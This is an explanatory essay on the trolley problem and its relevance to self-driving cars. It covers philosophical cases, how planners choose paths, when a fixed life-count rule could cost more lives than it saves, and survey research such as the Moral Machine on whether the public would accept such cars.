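# Counting lives in self-driving and logistics decisions, and how a fixed life-count rule can backfire

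## What is the trolley case, and what is a life-count rule?

The trolley case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway tram is about to kill several people, usually five, and someone can turn it onto another track where it will kill fewer, usually one. The version philosophers discuss today comes from a 1967 essay on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who used it as a minor illustration. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later wrote several variations and named it the "trolley problem".

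The case has since become relevant to engineering, because software that steers a vehicle might one day have to determine whom the vehicle hits. One answer is to give the software a life-count rule, a fixed rule to take the option with the fewest immediate deaths, counting every life equally and considering nothing else. Immediate deaths are those the event directly causes, such as the deaths of pedestrians struck by a car. A choice also has downstream effects, which are later consequences of how people and institutions respond to the choice or to knowing the rule behind it. Some of those consequences are deaths too, but the life-count rule doesn't count them, so it could cause more deaths than it prevents.

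### Foot's tram driver

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two stories. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track the tram enters will die. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both stories exchange one life for five, but Foot expected readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, and to be appalled at the judge.

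Foot used the two cases to test the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists use. It distinguishes what a person aims at, as an end or as a means, from what the person merely foresees, and holds that people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that they may not aim at. The judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver only foresees a death. Foot granted that this difference matters in practice. If the man on the side track survived by clinging to a foothold in the tunnel, the driver would not get down and kill him, but if the innocent man proved difficult to hang, the judge would have to have him killed another way.

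She did not think the doctrine was the real explanation. In her counterexample, doctors can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, but making the gas still seems wrong.

Foot's own explanation is that the negative duty not to injure people is normally stronger than the positive duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid others, and it doesn't follow from the tram case that he may. Foot concluded that we can reject double effect without accepting that "the size of the evil must always be our guide".

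Elizabeth Anscombe, whose short reply followed Foot's essay in the same journal, doubted that we are obliged to save the larger number, even where the numbers look decisive. She discussed another of Foot's examples, in which a doctor can give all of a scarce drug to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five. Anscombe saw nothing wrong with treating the one. She argued that the doctor would wrong none of the five, because none could claim that the drug was owed to him in particular. She agreed that "they are more" is a good reason for helping the five, but denied that a doctor who acts on some other reason acts badly. Anyone who installs a life-count rule rejects her view, because the rule requires saving the larger number.

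### Thomson's surgeon, bystander and footbridge

Foot had mentioned killing a person to make a life-saving serum from the body. Thomson turned this into a story about a transplant surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon could save all five by cutting him up for his organs. Thomson (1985) pointed out in *The Trolley Problem* that the surgeon and the tram driver would each achieve "a net saving of four lives", yet everybody she asked allowed the driver to turn and forbade the surgeon to operate. So the net saving cannot be the whole justification for turning the tram.

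Foot's account covers this because the surgeon would kill one person where he could have let five die, whereas the driver kills somebody either way. Thomson designed her next case as a counterexample to that account. In "Bystander at the Switch", the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. If he throws the switch, he kills one. By Foot's reasoning he must leave the switch alone, just as the surgeon must leave the young man alone, but Thomson felt he may throw it.

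Thomson introduced the footbridge case earlier, in a 1976 paper that also had a first version of the surgeon case and a passenger in the role later given to the bystander, as Mahon (2021) recounts in *Murderer At The Switch*. The only way to stop the tram is to push a very heavy man off a bridge and into its path. Almost nobody thinks this is permissible. But pushing him, like throwing the switch, turns a danger to five people into a danger to one, so redirecting a danger is not enough to excuse the killing. In 1976 Thomson's explanation was that the person at the switch does something to the tram, while the person on the bridge does something to the man. By 1985 she argued instead that shoving someone off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, while turning a tram does not. Mahon finds this weak, and it is hard to disagree, because the workman on the side track has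 a right not to die under a tram, and it makes little difference to him that nobody shoved him.

Thomson herself later denied, in "Turning the Trolley" (2008), that the bystander may turn the tram at all. Shaver (2011) lays out the argument in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. Suppose the bystander could also turn the tram onto himself. Morality does not require that sacrifice, so he may decline it, but then he cannot decently impose it on the workman. Without the extra option, a bystander who would have refused to die still may not sacrifice someone else, and even one who would have accepted is killing a man who has not consented, when he could permissibly do nothing.

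Shaver thinks the argument confuses a person's character with the rightness of what the person does. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five people has a poor character, but he should still blacken another person's toenail if that saves them. William FitzPatrick, in a chapter that Lillehammer introduces in *The Trolley Problem*, also defends the bystander. He holds that Thomson should not have changed her mind, and he appeals to reasonable norms for sharing risk in public places. The dispute is still open, but it does not affect the case of the original driver, since even in 2008 Thomson held that a driver who must kill one or five has to turn towards the one. How closely a self-driving car resembles that driver is a separate question.

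### Act and rule utilitarianism

People often describe turning the tram as the utilitarian choice. Utilitarianism judges things by total welfare, which is the sum of the benefits and harms to everyone, with a harm of a given size counting the same whoever suffers it. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best total consequences. According to rule utilitarianism, the right act follows the rules whose general acceptance has the best consequences. An act utilitarian considers the consequences of framing this man today, while a rule utilitarian considers what would happen if judges in general accepted a rule that let them frame people.

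According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), philosophers who judge acts by their consequences almost never advise people to decide by calculating consequences each time. People usually lack the information, and getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially in a hurry or when their own interests are involved. A more contentious reason is what the encyclopedia calls expectation effects. If everyone knew that everyone else would lie, steal or break a promise whenever doing so seemed to have better consequences, people might stop trusting one another. John Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down in such a society, while others, including Peter Singer and David Lewis, argued that it would not. Either way, most act utilitarians recommend ordinary rules such as "don't harm innocent others"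 and keep the calculation as the standard for judging the results.

A life-count rule differs from both of these views because it counts deaths instead of welfare and leaves out anything that happens after the event. A rule utilitarian might endorse it, but only after finding out how it affects a society that follows it.

### What the rule leaves out

First, a life-count rule does not count injuries. Suppose one path kills one person and another paralyses ten people but kills nobody. The rule requires the second path. That may or may not be the better outcome, but the rule would require the same path if the ten people were only bruised.

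The trolley case also leaves out probabilities. Foot stipulated that anyone on the track would die, then admitted that in real life this would hardly ever be certain. Lillehammer reports a similar complaint about the whole literature, that the standard cases treat harms as fixed and so ignore the ethics of risk. Suppose a car can either continue towards five people, each with a one-in-ten chance of dying, or swerve into one person who will certainly die. A rule that counts everyone in the car's path as dead makes the car swerve, even though swerving causes one expected death and going straight causes only half that. The usual fix, a sensible one, is to replace the life-count rule with a measure of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each injury or death by its severity and adds up the results for everyone at risk.

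The rule also leaves out who created the danger. Thomson imagined a case where the count is still five to one, but the five on the main track are Mafia members disguised as workmen, who have tied the one workman to the side track hoping that somebody will turn the tram onto him. In her 1976 paper, she compared track workers, who know the risks and are paid extra for them, with a convalescent whom the mayor has invited to eat his lunch on the side track. She concluded that nobody may turn the tram onto the convalescent.

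The Mafia story also illustrates the largest omission: everything that happens after the event or because people can predict it. The gangsters' plan works only if they can predict what a bystander will do. Foot discussed a similar worry about threats. If we must always prevent the greater evil, anyone who wants us to do something wrong need only threaten something worse. A person who notices this pattern can refuse to cooperate, but a machine with a fixed rule will keep following it until somebody rewrites it.

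### How a self-driving system chooses

A self-driving system repeats three steps many times a second. First, software uses data from cameras, radar and often lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) to estimate what is around the car, where each thing is and how fast it is moving. Next, it predicts several things that each road user might do over the next few seconds and estimates how likely each one is. Finally, the planner chooses the car's path and speed by comparing possible paths, and passes the best one to the steering and brakes. Some developers train a single neural network to do most of this.

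Many planners are optimisers, procedures that score every option and search for the one with the best score. The score comes from a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted penalties for things such as risk, delay, discomfort and rule-breaking. The software that assigns parcels to delivery vans works the same way, with different penalties. Anything the formula omits has no influence on the result, however much its writers care about it.

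A life-count rule would be a cost function with a single term, the number of immediate deaths. A planner could not drive a car with this rule alone, because nearly every available path on an ordinary road leads to no deaths. Those paths would all tie for first place, including one that leaves the car parked across both lanes. A real planner could use the rule only as a special instruction for emergencies, and even then it would have only estimates of who would die.

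### When the rule defeats its own aim

Someone who likes the life-count rule may reply that saving lives is what matters and that the omissions are a price worth paying. So judge the rule by lives alone. Call the option that it selects A and the alternative B. Let D(A) and D(B) be the immediate deaths under each, and L(A) and L(B) the later deaths that follow from each. The rule selects A because D(A) is smaller. But A costs more lives in total whenever D(A) + L(A) is greater than D(B) + L(B), which rearranges to:

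**L(A) − L(B) > D(B) − D(A)**

If the goal is to minimize deaths, the rule picks the wrong option when its choice leads to more extra deaths later than it saves immediately. With five lives against one, the right-hand side is 5 − 1 = 4, so four extra later deaths make a tie and five make the rule's choice worse. If the surgeon operates and the news leads five people to avoid clinics and die of illnesses that a check-up would have caught, the operation causes one more death than it prevents. When the later deaths are uncertain, the formula uses their expected number, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 extra deaths counts as five. The left-hand side can also be negative. If people come to trust a car more because it counts lives, and leave a more dangerous one at home, the rule does better than its immediate score suggests.

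Four lives is probably a comfortable margin for a single human driver's decision, since hardly anyone changes their habits because of what one stranger did in one crash. A fleet is different because every vehicle in it follows the same rule, and people can learn what the rule is. Suppose one widely reported crash leads 50 million people to travel slightly differently, and the change adds one chance in ten million to each person's risk of death. That increase is too small for any individual to notice, but the expected total is five deaths, which is more than the four-life margin.

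The same thing can happen without any famous crash, because five-against-one choices are rare while a known rule can affect every journey. Let a share *f* of journeys involve a five-against-one choice, and let the rule add an average of *e* later deaths per journey, compared with whatever the cars would otherwise do. The rule saves 4*f* lives per journey and causes *e* deaths, so it backfires when *e* is greater than 4*f*. With invented figures, a fleet that makes a billion journeys a year and meets the choice once in every 100 million will meet it ten times and save 40 lives. If the rule adds one death for every 20 million journeys, it causes 50 deaths. A larger fleet doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies the lives saved and the added deaths equally. The rarer the emergency, the smaller the side effect needed to outweigh the lives saved.

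## How well does the trolley case describe a self-driving car's choices?

Philosophers and engineers began comparing self-driving cars to runaway trams between about 2013 and 2015. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) cites one of the earliest papers, in which the philosopher Patrick Lin wrote that the trolley problem "may now occur in the real world". Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, described a case in which a car is crossing a two-lane bridge and a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

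The engineer and philosopher Jason Millar published the tunnel problem in 2014. You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. A life-count rule doesn't settle the choice, since one person dies either way. With a second passenger aboard, the rule would have the car hit the child. Millar also asked who should decide. He compared the choice to an end-of-life medical decision and doubted that engineers have the authority to make it for the passenger.

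Critics soon replied that cases like these describe almost nothing a self-driving car does. They gave several reasons, some much better than others.

### Uncertain outcomes

The person deciding in the trolley case knows what will happen on each track, but a self-driving car has to act on probabilities. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, pointed out that a real car in the tunnel case could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, so that the child might survive by moving just far enough out of the way. He also described a car on an ordinary street that must decide whether to change lanes. It estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear.

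Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that thinking about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts", so the trolley case is a poor guide. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, think this is easy to fix, because a philosopher can simply stipulate that the switch has an 80 percent chance of working. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a more thorough answer based on the standard model of decisions under risk. List the ways the world might be, *w*. Give each a probability *p(w)*, and give the result of each action *a* in each of those worlds a value *u(a, w)*. Then choose the action with the highest total:

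**Σ p(w) × u(a, w)**

A self-driving car's uncertainty is entirely about how likely each outcome is. Trolley cases are about what makes one outcome worse than another, and a car needs an answer to that question however uncertain the outcomes are.

Keeling is right about this, but cases with fixed outcomes leave out how certain each death is. Compare killing one person for certain with exposing a hundred people to a one percent chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, yet many people would treat them differently. Goodall notes that nobody consults the official value of a statistical life (the sum a public body will spend to prevent one expected death) before deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests that a life should count for more as its loss becomes more certain. Keeling's *u* could include that extra weight, but a designer can't work out how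 large it should be from cases in which every death is certain.

### Rules written in advance

Foot's driver decides once, during the emergency, while a car company decides beforehand for every vehicle it runs. In a 2016 World Economic Forum article, Lin remarked that a programmed collision is premeditated. The philosopher Frances Kamm had imagined a similar case in 1996, in which somebody must program a self-driving ambulance either always to hurry dying patients to hospital, even if it runs over pedestrians on the way, or never to do so.

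Because a car's software is designed in advance, a choice about how it handles one situation can also affect how it handles others. Basl and Behrends illustrate this with two programmers who are training a car's software on examples. One wants half the examples to be unavoidable crashes, because the car must do the right thing in them. The other replies that such crashes are very rare, and that so much training on them could make the car drive worse in normal traffic, or even crash more often. If both want to save as many lives as possible and the second programmer is right, they should leave these crashes out and not install the life-count rule, even if the finished car will, in a narrow range of cases, hit five people to avoid one.

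Roff (2018) adds in *The folly of trolleys* that a car never faces a single moment of choice. She expected self-driving cars to use software that keeps an estimate of surroundings it can only partly observe, and looks for the series of actions with the best expected total reward. Teaching such a system to handle trolley cases would take hundreds or thousands of practice runs, and engineers would first have to label the right answer. Since philosophers don't agree on that answer, Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers give the system. That seems sensible, although examining an objective still requires some view of what it should contain.

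### Who created the danger

Companies that put self-driving cars on the road can't set aside the question of who is responsible for a crash. In discussions of the trolley case, Nyholm says, teachers usually tell philosophy students to do so when they ask whether the person at the switch would go to prison. After a Google car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted part of the responsibility and promised to improve how its software predicted buses. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Uber offered her family a settlement.

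Fault may also affect who should bear the danger. Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both object that the standard trolley case makes everyone equally innocent, while in traffic one person's recklessness often puts the others at risk. Chris Gerdes, an engineering professor at Stanford, goes further in Stanford HAI's *designing ethical self driving cars*, saying that the car should resolve a conflict with whoever created it and never swerve away from a bicycle into another car that is obeying the law. Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that even if one should turn the trolley, a car should swerve only if it can do so without putting others at risk.

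This is a strong objection to the life-count rule but a weaker one to trolley cases in general, since Thomson already raised the question of who had accepted the danger in her convalescent example. Gerdes's and Lawlor's principles work best in emergencies. In ordinary driving, every overtaking manoeuvre puts some risk on people who have done nothing wrong, so a car that could never add any such risk could not be driven at all.

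### Would a well-designed car ever meet the case?

*Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, lists the conditions for a trolley case on the road. The driver must see a fatal collision coming in time to consider another path, must have only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and must still be able to steer onto it. One guess, from the blog post *Yikes*, is that such events are hundreds of billions of miles apart.

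That guess allows a rough calculation, though it isn't data. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, at 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. If a five-against-one choice came up once every 300 billion miles, there would be 11 a year, and hitting the one person instead of the five every time would save 44 lives. Making ordinary driving an eighth of one percent safer would save more. These figures strongly support the programmer who wants to train for normal traffic.

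People in the industry often say that self-driving cars don't face the trolley problem. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's parent company Alphabet, said that its cars had never had to choose between a pushchair and a grandmother, as Techdirt reported in *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up*. David Twohig, who used to work at the robotaxi company Waymo, made a stronger claim in a 2026 interview reported in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He said that journalists and philosophers discuss the problem but engineers don't, because they design the car never to get into that situation and never to react too late.

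In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich finds a tension in the trolley case: a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, while one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the car is working normally and something is within its braking distance, braking hard in a straight line is always the safest response.

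Twohig's "never" can hold only if the car can stop within the stretch of road that is certain to stay clear. Assume that the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 17 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 7 metres from 30 km/h. If a child could step out from behind a parked van 3 metres ahead, the car must be travelling at less than about 19 km/h to stop in time. A company could meet this condition only by having its cars drive very slowly past every row of parked cars.

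It would also require that other road users never create a danger faster than the car can escape it. Goodall's bus breaks this condition, and it is also a problem for Davnall, because the car's brakes can't slow the bus. Finally, the car's own equipment and software would have to work, or fail in a way that leaves a safe way out. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), a campaigner's critique, reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 because they kept driving into closed construction zones. California banned them from its freeways that November, after three more did the same. None of these cars had to choose between victims, but they show that a fleet can repeatedly end up where its designers meant it never to go. Twohig is probably right that forced choices are extremely rare, but no design can guarantee that they never happen.

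### Speed and street design

The child stepping out from behind the van may create a dilemma for a car travelling at 50 km/h, but not for one at 19 km/h. Whoever chose the speed settled whether a dilemma could arise long before she stepped out. Nassim JafariNaimi objects to trolley cases partly for this reason. She argues that they reduce ethics to quantities and immediate outcomes, when the consequences of real decisions are "broad and long ranging". The novelist Dorothy Allison reacted similarly to a story about one lifeboat and two groups of drowning people, asking why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

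A change to the street, such as a kerb, might remove the need for a self-driving car to choose whom to hit. Streetsblog USA's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) discusses Gerdes's choice between hitting a cyclist and hitting an oncoming car, and proposes a protected cycle lane that no car can enter. Hatlestad points to Helsinki, which went from July 2024 to July 2025 without a traffic death, largely by slowing traffic.

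These are good reasons to spend more effort on streets than on crash rules, but cars still have to drive on existing streets, many of which have no protected lane. Himmelreich's proposal is more useful to a car designer. He would study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. How fast to approach that crossing is also an ethical question, because going slower protects pedestrians but delays everyone else.

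### What idealised cases are good for

Keeling thinks trolley cases matter even if no self-driving car ever faces one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law helps predict how real gases behave. Similarly, he says, people can use an artificial case to isolate one feature of an action and test whether it matters morally.

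Keeling applies this to the claim that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake, in which case the motorcycle would kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If only harm matters, or if the car follows a life-count rule, it must hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and if he is right, the difference between killing people and letting them die matters as well.

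One weakness of the comparison with physics is that physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one, but nobody can measure how far a moral intuition about a skidding motorcyclist carries over to a busy junction. Keeling also accepts that a car can't use verdicts on trolley cases as instructions, since it won't know for certain how many people are involved, let alone each person's chance of survival. He wants the cases to inform the people who design the car.

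### The statistical trolley

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, defend the comparison in a different way. A bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle and makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, though this might be hard to see in any single crash. Similarly, in their "statistical trolley", small differences in how cars brake or where they sit in a lane determine who gets hurt over millions of miles.

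Goodall found a real example in a patent filed by Google engineers. In it, a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it moves slightly towards the small car, because a collision with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group being asked.

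In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, its fleet makes this pass a billion times, and the lorry driver is never hurt. The figures below are invented.

| How the car passes | Deaths in the car | Cyclists' deaths | Total per billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the gap | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 cm nearer the cyclist | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 cm nearer the lorry | 11 | 2 | 13 |
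| Waits behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Moving 20 cm towards the cyclist adds two in a billion to the cyclist's risk on each pass, which nobody on the road would notice. Across the fleet, three fewer people die in the cars and two more cyclists die. Under the life-count rule, almost every pass would be a tie. If the designers use expected deaths instead and don't let the car wait, they will choose the second row because it has nine deaths rather than ten.

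The cyclists could reasonably complain that they take on extra risk to make passengers safer and get nothing in return. If the designers weighted a cyclist's death more than one and a half times as heavily as a passenger's, staying in the middle of the gap would be better than moving towards the cyclist. Goodall raises the same kind of problem with two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that must hit one of them and always minimises harm will hit the one with the helmet, which penalises him for being careful.

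Thomson's question about when someone may turn a danger onto another person therefore still applies to cars, although the danger is now a small probability and nobody can identify the victims, even afterwards. Designers have to decide how to distribute risk among groups of people and how much time to give up to reduce it. Waiting behind the cyclist is by far the safest option in the table, but a billion five-second waits would take about 1.4 million hours.

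*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines ethical driving as taking account of the good and bad effects of the car's actions on all road users. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reports tests of a driving program called EthicAR in four everyday situations. In one, EthicAR stayed well behind a cyclist and did not overtake, which kept the risk to the cyclist low but made the people in the car wait.

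## Would people accept a car that counts lives, and what follows if they refuse?

A life-count rule can only save lives if people use the cars that follow it. In some emergencies the rule would make a car kill its own passenger, which could put customers off. If they keep driving themselves, and human drivers crash more often than the cars would have, the extra deaths are a downstream effect of the rule. This is an example of the adoption effect, the change in deaths that follows when a rule makes people slower or quicker to adopt a safer technology.

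### Six surveys on sacrificing the passenger

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. The journal *Science* published the final version in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's annotated copy, *Driving on autopilot*, gives the total as 1,928 participants. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and were paid 25 cents each. The researchers called cars "utilitarian" if they minimise casualties, which is close to following a life-count rule.

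In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. Of these, 76% thought the sacrifice was more moral (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%). They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), giving a median of 85. Fewer of them, 67%, expected companies to program cars that way.

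In the second survey, 451 people judged whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, which is a tie under a life-count rule. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians until it matched the level in the first survey.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some versions with a member of their family. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, with an interval of 54 to 66 on the 100-point scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that would protect them by killing ten or twenty pedestrians. The fourth survey found a similar gap. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the one that kills its passenger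 to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in their own.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each would rather ride in one that doesn't. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, so the researchers asked about one in their last two surveys. The 376 people in the fifth survey rated the sacrifice as highly moral (a median of 70), but their support for enforcing it by law averaged below 50 in every version. Support was highest when a self-driving car could save ten people, and the interval around that average was still only 33 to 46. In the sixth survey, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 21 with such a law and 59 without it.

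The paper concludes from this only that a law requiring cars to count lives "may paradoxically increase casualties by postponing the adoption of a safer technology". It does not claim that the cars themselves would kill more people in crashes. In the terms of the inequality given earlier, the law reduces immediate deaths but may increase later ones.

The surveys are good evidence that people dislike the idea, but weak evidence of how many would refuse the car. A likelihood of 21 out of 100 doesn't reliably predict sales, especially when it comes from people who have just pictured their own death or their child's. The same people rated the car both with and without the law, which probably made the difference look larger to them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these opinions came at the very start of a new public issue and might not last.

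The dislike is also out of proportion to the danger. In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan advise companies to talk about a passenger's absolute risk. An average American's risk of dying on the road in 2024 was about 1 in 8,700. If the earlier guess of 11 five-against-one choices a year is right, and the car kills a lone passenger every time, that adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 31 million across about 340 million people. A car that made ordinary driving 1% safer would reduce a passenger's risk by about 35 times that amount.

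Buyers may not make this calculation, though. Shariff and colleagues note that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, but none of the other 40,200 or so American road deaths that year got that coverage. A car that deliberately killed its owner would surely get as much attention. They also point out that a car that always protects its passenger could outrage everybody else. That anger might delay adoption too. The six surveys asked about buying cars, so they can't show which delay would be longer.

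### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers, with Edmond Awad and others, built a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. The pictures varied nine things: the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The team used the choices to estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others.

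*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) drew on about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to spare those crossing legally and those of higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of East Asian and Islamic countries, and people in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing more lives.

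In these results, people want the car to save the larger number of lives, but many of their other choices conflict with counting each life equally. Goodall told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that the public had suggested some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals".

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray thought the format had produced much of this inequality, because a visitor who believed a car should ignore sex still had to pick the man or the woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those without that option, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those who had it chose equal treatment. In a further study of 993 people, 89.9% preferred a car that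 considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, to one that also considered who they were.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the third option, equal treatment, was the only one without the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each feature after making their choices, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preferences for humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally remained, but the preference for high status disappeared. This test isn't neutral either, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, although more than 99% of visitors moved at least one.

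Both sides agree that people prefer to save more lives. In Bigman and Gray's survey, whether to save more people or fewer was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. Their criticism makes the public look more favourable to a life-count rule, because it undercuts much of the evidence that people want some lives to count more than others.

People disagree more about whether a car should ignore age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "treat them equally" doesn't tell a car what to do when it must hit one of two people. They gave 102 participants three concrete ways of ignoring personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for a man and a woman, 74%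 for a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% for a child and an elderly person. Staying on course was the most popular of the three impartial options. The sample is small, but a life-count rule needs a tiebreaker whenever the numbers are equal, and these options could provide one.

### Time pressure and a way to abstain

Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, used slightly more realistic dilemmas. They showed 406 people eight scenes in which a car could continue into pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. Some people had only 15 seconds to answer, and everyone could choose "no preference". Of all the answers, 62.5% were to swerve, 18.6% to continue and 18.9% "no preference". Time pressure made little difference, as 64% of the hurried answers were to swerve, compared with 61% of the others.

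People often rejected the life-count rule when it favoured a car's passengers over a pedestrian. In some scenes the car carried three people and had a green light, while one pedestrian was crossing. The rule would have the car continue, but people chose this in only 34% of answers. In 46% they chose to swerve, endangering three passengers to spare one pedestrian. When the car had a red light, they chose to swerve in 59%. So although people leaned towards saving the larger number, many also thought a car's passengers should bear the danger it creates.

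The same survey shows that willingness to use these cars is unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average willingness was 0.56 after neutral descriptions, 0.43 after descriptions of crashes and 0.69 after descriptions that compared the crashes with those of human drivers. Everyone saw the descriptions in that order, which may have affected the size of the changes. Still, a few sentences about crash statistics changed people's willingness considerably, even though the way the car chose its victims stayed the same.

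Researchers have also given these questions to language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used the third survey's dilemma, including the question about buying the car, and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tested models given personas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 crash scenarios and measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human averages. A model that scores well closely matches those averages, including the preference for saving high-status people, which respondents rejected when they could set a slider, but its score doesn't show who would ride in the car.

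### How long a delay cancels the benefit

The adoption effect depends on how many lives the rule saves and how many people die if it delays adoption. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and self-driving cars would prevent half of those deaths. Suppose also that 20 of the remaining 20,000 deaths, or 0.1%, happen in true dilemmas where a car that protects its passenger kills five people and a car with a life-count rule would kill one. The rule would reduce those 20 deaths to four, saving 16 lives a year.

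Now compare two futures over 30 years. In one, cars without the rule replace human drivers on the first day. In the other, a law requires the rule, and the cars arrive *T* years later because people hesitate to buy them. Each year of delay costs 20,000 lives. After the delay, the rule saves 16 lives a year for the rest of the period. The two futures have equal deaths when:

**20,000 × T = 16 × (30 − T)**

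This gives a break-even delay of *T* = 480 ÷ 20,016, or about 0.024 years (nine days). If the law delays the cars for longer than that, the delay causes more deaths than the law prevents over the whole 30 years.

More generally, let *a* be the share of all road deaths that the cars prevent and *r* the further share that the rule prevents. Then the break-even delay is:

**T = 30 × r ÷ (a + r)**

The total number of road deaths does not affect the result, just as the size of the fleet did not earlier. The next table keeps the five-against-one choice and the 30 years, and varies the other two assumptions.

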